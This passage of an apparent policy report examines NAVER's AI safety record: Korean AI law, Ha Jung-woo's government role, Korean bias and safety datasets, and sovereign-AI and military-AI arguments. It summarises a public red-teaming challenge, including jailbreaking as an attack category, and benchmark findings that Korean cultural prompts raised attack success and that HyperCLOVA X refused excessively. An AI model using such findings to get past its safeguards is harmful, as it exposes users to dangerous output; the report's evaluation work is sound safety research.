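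The transparency duties clearly apply to NAVER's chatbots and AI search. A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using it and label what it produces, with a clear notice when people might mistake artificial images, sound or video for real ones. These duties probably explain the similar promise in ASF 2.0.

The Act's duties on high-impact AI apply in areas such as health care, hiring, loan screening and transport, where a bad decision can seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights. A company must manage the risks, be able to explain the results as far as technically possible, protect users and keep a human in charge. These duties would apply if NAVER's financial business used AI to decide who gets a loan. It is less clear whether they cover health answers in AI Tab, because general information from a search service is not obviously medical care.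 A company that is unsure whether the duties apply can ask the science ministry.

The strictest safety duties probably do not reach NAVER's own models. They require a developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to report to the government, but they start at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations for each parameter and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data), a model the size of the original HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters, would need about 82 trillion tokens to get there:

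10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³

That is an enormous amount of text for a Korean-centred model, so the law leaves the gravest risks largely to NAVER's voluntary rules. This makes the weakening of those rules in 2026 more important. Where the Act does apply, the maximum fine is 30 million won, which is trivial for a company of NAVER's size, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

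### Ha Jung-woo on regulation

While Ha ran the Future AI Center, he also took part in the debate over this law. At a National Assembly seminar on 31 July 2024, he called for a basic law on AI and said the country should now treat AI as a matter of national security, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*. He wanted parliament to prepare the law carefully, which he expected to take a long time. He suggested that parliament quickly pass separate laws in the meantime to promote the AI industry and teach the public about AI.

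Four weeks later, the fallback had become Ha's main recommendation. In MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), he advised the government and parliament to concentrate on narrower laws for industry promotion and user education rather than on an all-encompassing law.

This change is smaller than it looks. Both accounts include the same two narrower laws and the worry that Korea is falling behind, but the August one no longer includes support for working on a basic law at the same time. Neither account mentions Ha, who then headed a safety unit, asking for binding safety duties on developers. Parliament did not take the August advice and passed the basic law that December.

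In May 2024 Ha was also contributing as a technical expert to a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*. He was not one of the body's 39 members, and experts from Kakao and several universities were helping too. Around the same time, NAVER joined the AI safety group at MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, and worked on shared safety tests.

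### From NAVER to the government

As presidential secretary for AI from June 2025, Ha helped set up the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries. Ha resigned in April 2026 to stand in a parliamentary by-election in Busan.

On 17 June, 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, reported in ZDNet Korea that Ha would become minister for small businesses and start-ups, succeeding Han Seong-sook, herself a former chief executive of NAVER. Two days later the same outlet reported that Ha was going to the Strategy Committee instead. The committee's post of full-time vice-chair was still empty on 6 August, as 박 (2026) complained in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*. President Lee named Ha to the post on 30 August, and he took office the next day.

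Ha's priorities in office are close to those he had at NAVER. He told reporters on 31 August that Korea must be able to build competitive frontier AI itself, in case other countries restrict access to their best models. He named data centre building permits when asked which regulation most urgently needed attention. He also stressed security, and the committee is working on a scheme for finding and reporting software vulnerabilities.

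There is a potential conflict of interest. NAVER builds AI models and runs data centres, so it stands to gain from public money for AI models and faster permits for data centres. Ha's committee has influence over both because it gives its opinion on AI budgets and has a say in how the government evaluates its ministries.

In Ha's defence, other Korean companies would gain from the same policies, and the case for domestic models does not depend on NAVER building them. The science ministry, not the committee, runs the state's foundation model project. Few people in Korea have built large models without ever working for a company with a stake in the outcome. But these points justify hiring Ha more than they justify letting him advise on decisions that affect NAVER in particular. A published rule barring him from advising on those decisions would solve most of the problem.

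## Korean-language safety research and the case for sovereign AI

NAVER's 2024 framework names three Korean safety datasets: SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ. Researchers at NAVER AI Lab and several universities released all three in 2023, before the Future AI Center existed. NAVER promotes sovereign AI by arguing that a model needs local knowledge to be safe, and these datasets are some of the best evidence for that claim.

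### What a translated test misses

BBQ, a widely used English test of bias, tells a language model a short story about two people from different social groups and asks which of them did something. One BBQ item concerns drug use, which Americans tend to associate with poor people. *KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) points out that in Korea the stereotype is about rich people.

If a Korean chatbot is asked whether a rich person or a poor person takes drugs, with no hint of which one does, picking the rich person is a biased answer by Korean standards. A translated version of the BBQ bias test would count that answer as going against the stereotype. Because the test subtracts such answers from the biased ones, the chatbot would look less prejudiced the more often it gave them.

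The KoBBQ team, from the science university KAIST and NAVER AI Lab, sorted through BBQ's story templates by hand. They dropped those that made no sense in Korea, such as one about Americans and guns, and changed the target group where Koreans hold the same stereotype about a different group. They also wrote new templates on region of origin, family structure, political orientation and education. They then surveyed 100 South Koreans about each stereotype and removed any that more than half did not recognize as a stereotype. KoBBQ has 268 templates and 76,048 samples in 12 categories.

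In half of the test the story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The bias score for these cases is:

(stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ all answers

A score of 0 means no lean either way, and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. The team ran the models in August and September 2023, so these results are history:

| Model | Correct when the story lacks the answer | Bias score in those cases | Correct when the story gives the answer |
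|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.5% | 0.026 | 95.9% |
| CLOVA X (NAVER) | 86.0% | 0.058 | 77.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.9% | 0.165 | 85.8% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 0.156 | 87.6% |

NAVER's chatbot, CLOVA X, was much better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding guesses but worse at finding an answer when one was available. This would fit a model that answers "unknown" too readily. GPT-4 outperformed CLOVA X on every measure. NAVER has since merged CLOVA X into newer search features, according to *Naver winds down services to bolster AI, commerce businesses* (Lee, 2026).

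Jin and colleagues also compared KoBBQ with a machine translation of BBQ. On the items where the target group differs in Korea, GPT-3.5 had a bias score of 0.080 on KoBBQ and 0.034 on the translation. Most models had higher bias scores on KoBBQ, though GPT-4 scored higher on the translation for these items. Some of the gap may come from poor translation, since a model that misreads a story is less likely to show bias in its answer.

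### SQuARe and KoSBi: filtering what a model says

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) covers three kinds of difficult questions that polite users ask: divisive ones (should school meals be free?), ethical ones (should you give up your seat to an elderly person?) and requests for predictions (should you invest in Samsung?). An acceptable answer must be harmless and still address the question. Asked about Samsung, a model might explain that future share prices are hard to know and urge caution.

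The team included people from NAVER AI Lab, NAVER Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST, and Ha was a co-author. They collected 18,566 Korean news headlines and petition titles and had HyperCLOVA write questions about them, then acceptable and unacceptable answers. A filter picked out the answers that were hardest to classify, and 258 paid workers labelled the material. The dataset has about 49,000 sensitive questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones.

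The researchers then trained a small classifier on these labels. For each question, a language model generated eight answers and the classifier chose the most acceptable. Human judges found that this cut the share of unacceptable answers from 45.1% to 20.8% for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4% to 7.8% for GPT-3. With the filter, HyperCLOVA did only about as well as GPT-3 did without it. The classifier was right about three-quarters of the time, and the human labellers often disagreed about what was acceptable.

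*KoSBi* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to social bias. A team from NAVER and Seoul National University, again including Ha, used HyperCLOVA to generate 34,214 pairs of a context and a following sentence. The pairs cover 72 social groups in 15 categories, including marital status and region of origin, and 200 workers labelled them safe or unsafe. The context matters because "Yes, that is true" is harmless on its own but harmful after a claim that some group is always lazy. Classifiers trained on older Korean hate speech data did badly on KoSBi, probably because those datasets mostly contain open abuse.

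Choosing the safest of eight sentences reduced unsafe output by an average of 16.5 percentage points across two sizes of HyperCLOVA and GPT-3. The gain in safe sentences ranged from large for disability to almost none for marital status, so a company that looked only at the average could easily miss a group that the filter barely protects.

### The red teaming challenge of April 2024

On 11 April 2024, in the country's first event of its kind, members of the public tried to provoke unwanted responses from four Korean models, made by NAVER, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. The science ministry hosted the challenge, and NAVER was the principal partner. NAVER's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024) puts attendance at over a thousand, while The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* gives about 700 participants. The larger figure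 may include people who came for the conference on the second day.

Participants held about 20,000 conversations with the models, in seven categories of harm:

- human rights violations, such as instructions for secretly tracking someone
- disinformation, including facts the model made up
- inconsistency, where a model contradicts itself
- cyberattacks, such as malicious code or phishing emails
- bias and discrimination
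- illegal content
- jailbreaking, or getting around a model's built-in restrictions

NAVER reports that 42% of all attacks led to wrong information, and that bias and discrimination was the second most frequent type of attack. The 42% may be the share of attempts aimed at disinformation rather than the share that worked, because NAVER gives the figure in answer to a question about where participants concentrated their attacks. NAVER gives no results for individual models, so the event provides little evidence about whether CLOVA X was safer than its rivals.

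In its account, NAVER mentions the Future AI Center as a sign of its commitment to safety but does not say the center organised the challenge. Ha gave the keynote on the second day, and Lee Hwaran, a lead author on SQuARe and KoSBi, spoke as head of NAVER's AI safety team.

### HyperCLOVA X's safety results since then

In the same month, NAVER's developers published a technical report that compared HyperCLOVA X with competing models on truthfulness and bias tests. NAVER chose both the tests and the competitors. HyperCLOVA X averaged 67.32, which The Asia Business Daily reported was six to seven points above Meta's Llama 2.

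NAVER's later reports contain less on safety. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the company warns that it cannot fully guarantee harmless output. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) mentions training for harmlessness and adherence to the company's ethics guidelines, but its main evaluation covers text, images and agent tasks and includes no safety scores. Anyone may download this model, so safety scores would have been useful to outsiders.

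Outside researchers have filled some of the gap. Jin, Kang and colleagues turned KoBBQ's stories into a writing test in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025). They hid which character did what, asked ten models to continue the story, and checked whether the models assigned the roles by stereotype. In Korean, HyperCLOVA X was neutral in 55% of cases and had a bias score of 0.188, the fifth highest in a range from 0.126 to 0.250. The KAIST team also found that models with less bias on KoBBQ's multiple-choice test were not less biased in their stories, so a good KoBBQ score is weak evidence that a chatbot will write fairly.

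*KSAFE-MM* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images. Prompts with more Korean cultural content raised the rate of successful attacks from 29.4% to 38.2%. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports that HyperCLOVA X had the lowest rate of successful attacks on the culture-specific part, but also the highest rate of refusals. This is the most favourable recent result for NAVER, but the refusals are a large qualification, because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing everything and still be useless. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), from NAVER's rival KT, addresses this by scoring excessive refusals alongside unsafe answers. NAVER would do well to adopt the same approach.

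*ROK-FORTRESS*, by the American company Scale AI and the Korean AI Safety Institute, separates the effect of language from that of setting. Its 1,235 tasks cover weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Where a task mentions particular places or institutions, the researchers wrote it in both English and Korean, with both American and Korean details, replacing a US test site, for example, with a Korean one. The models generally gave less harmful help in Korean, although the researchers had expected Korean settings to slip past safeguards designed in the West. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks meant to get around safeguards and asked directly for the harmful information, the effect shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones.

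### The argument for sovereign AI

NAVER's founder, Lee Hae-jin, made the cultural case at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"* reported the speech. Together with a statement by Choi a month later, the argument runs as follows:

1. A search engine offers a list of results to choose from, while a chatbot gives one answer. It therefore has more influence, especially over children.
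2. If a handful of AI models dominate, people will learn their history and culture from those models' answers. Lee quoted George Orwell's line that those who control the past control the future.
3. Local context affects a model's safety as well as its performance. This is Choi's addition, in NAVER's announcement of the 2024 framework.
4. Countries and regions therefore need their own models, which NAVER offers to help them build.

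Ha's version of the case for sovereign AI is that other countries might cut off access to their best models. This argument is more about security of supply, so it would hold even if foreign models understood Korea perfectly.

The datasets support the third premise. KoBBQ shows that a safety test needs local knowledge, and SQuARe and KoSBi show that Korean data makes models safer in Korean. None of them tests the first two premises. A researcher could test those by asking foreign and Korean models the same disputed questions about Korean history and measuring how far the answers shift readers' opinions.

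The argument's weak step is from the third premise to the conclusion. NAVER's research found that Korean data improved GPT-3, an American model, and GPT-4 outscored CLOVA X on a Korean test that NAVER helped design. These comparisons are old and not entirely fair, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on human feedback and NAVER had not done the same for HyperCLOVA. But they show that a country can get much of the safety benefit by adding local data and tests to a foreign model.

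Lee could reply that a foreign company decides whether to use the Korean data, and can change or withdraw its model at any time. This is a good reply for models that customers can use only through the developer's servers, but a weaker one for models that a Korean company can download, adapt and keep.

NAVER also has a commercial interest, because it sells sovereign AI. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it's a reason to check whether cheaper remedies would work. The interest is clearest abroad, where any model NAVER builds comes from a foreign supplier, which is the situation Lee warned about. NAVER responds that it will develop such models jointly with local governments and companies. How much that helps depends on who holds the finished model and can retrain it without NAVER.

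The objection I would expect users to care about most is that local control may serve a government instead of them.

One example of a Korean harm in *KSAFE-MM* is the false claim that North Korea was behind the May 18 uprising, the 1980 pro-democracy revolt in Gwangju. A Korean developer is more likely than a foreign one to know that this claim is false and hurtful. But a Korean government that wanted people to believe it would also find a Korean developer easier to pressure.

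Lee's best defence is that he called for many diverse models, not one official model per country. Several competing Korean models, with foreign ones still available, would make it harder for anyone to impose a single version of history. NAVER's own products are part of this problem, because a dominant Korean service could also narrow people's view of history. NAVER's search agent, AI Tab, has more than 10 million monthly users.

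### The government's foundation model project

In June 2025 the Korean government launched a project to build domestic models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government picked five teams, including one led by NAVER Cloud. ZDNet Korea reported in July 2026 that NAVER Cloud and NC AI had failed to advance early that year.

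The project compared the models on performance and independence, and NAVER was open to criticism on the latter. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, from January 2026, uses the vision encoder design of Qwen2.5-VL, a Chinese model, to process images. The team also adapted an OpenAI tool for splitting text into tokens and used a small Qwen model to help select Korean training documents. NAVER does not link these choices to the government's review, so they are only a possible reason for the result.

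Borrowed parts matter less to the case for sovereign AI than they may seem to. NAVER kept training the vision encoder to teach it Korean landmarks and text, and nobody abroad can switch off a component that NAVER already has. A model with a Chinese encoder could also be safer in Korean than one made entirely in Korea. If the goal is safety, the government should put more weight on Korean safety tests than on where each part came from.

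NAVER's exit also separates the national case for sovereign AI from the company's interest, since Korea still had other candidates. A second cut in August left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate frontier AI programme, worth 4.7 trillion won, in March (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

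NAVER found another route into state-backed AI in September 2026, when the government selected a consortium led by NAVER Cloud to develop a cybersecurity model (*Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, The Korea Herald, 2026). NAVER committed 4,000 of its own AI chips, worth about 200 billion won. In an interview with 장 (*2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, 2026), the company argued that Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones. This is a stronger case for a domestic model than the cultural one, because adding Korean data to a foreign service would not keep that service running in a crisis.

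### Military AI

NAVER Cloud moved further into defence in 2026. In June it presented HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model optimised for military use on equipment such as drones and tactical vehicles, according to OECD's *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea*. In July it agreed with a Korea University research center to develop AI for command, control and battlefield awareness, according to OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*. Both entries are AI-generated summaries in a database of AI incidents and hazards, where the work is listed as a possible future danger that has caused no known harm.

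By August NAVER had a dedicated defence AI team and had sent engineers to adapt its systems for the military. Chiang (2026) reported in *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles* that the company sees defence as its next source of growth.

The supply argument applies well to military AI, because armies have good reasons to avoid depending on a foreign company. Lee's concern for children and cultural diversity is not relevant to this use. The worry about local control is more pressing now that the customer is the state.

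No known NAVER safety document has a rule specifically for military use. The existing rules fit it badly:

- The ethics principles ask developers to design services that harm nobody. A system that helps soldiers find targets may lead to deaths when it works as intended.
- The misuse matrix of 2024 would treat a battlefield model as special-purpose and either limit it to authorised users or ban it. An army would easily count as authorised, and the ban depends on the undefined "need for guardrails".
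- ASF 2.0 does not explain how NAVER would rate a military system that falls outside its special domains.

NAVER's defence contracts are not public and may contain stricter terms. The company could still publish a short policy stating which military systems it refuses to build and whether a person must approve any use of force. The AI Safety Center would be the natural choice to write it, although there is no public sign that the center has reviewed any of the defence work.
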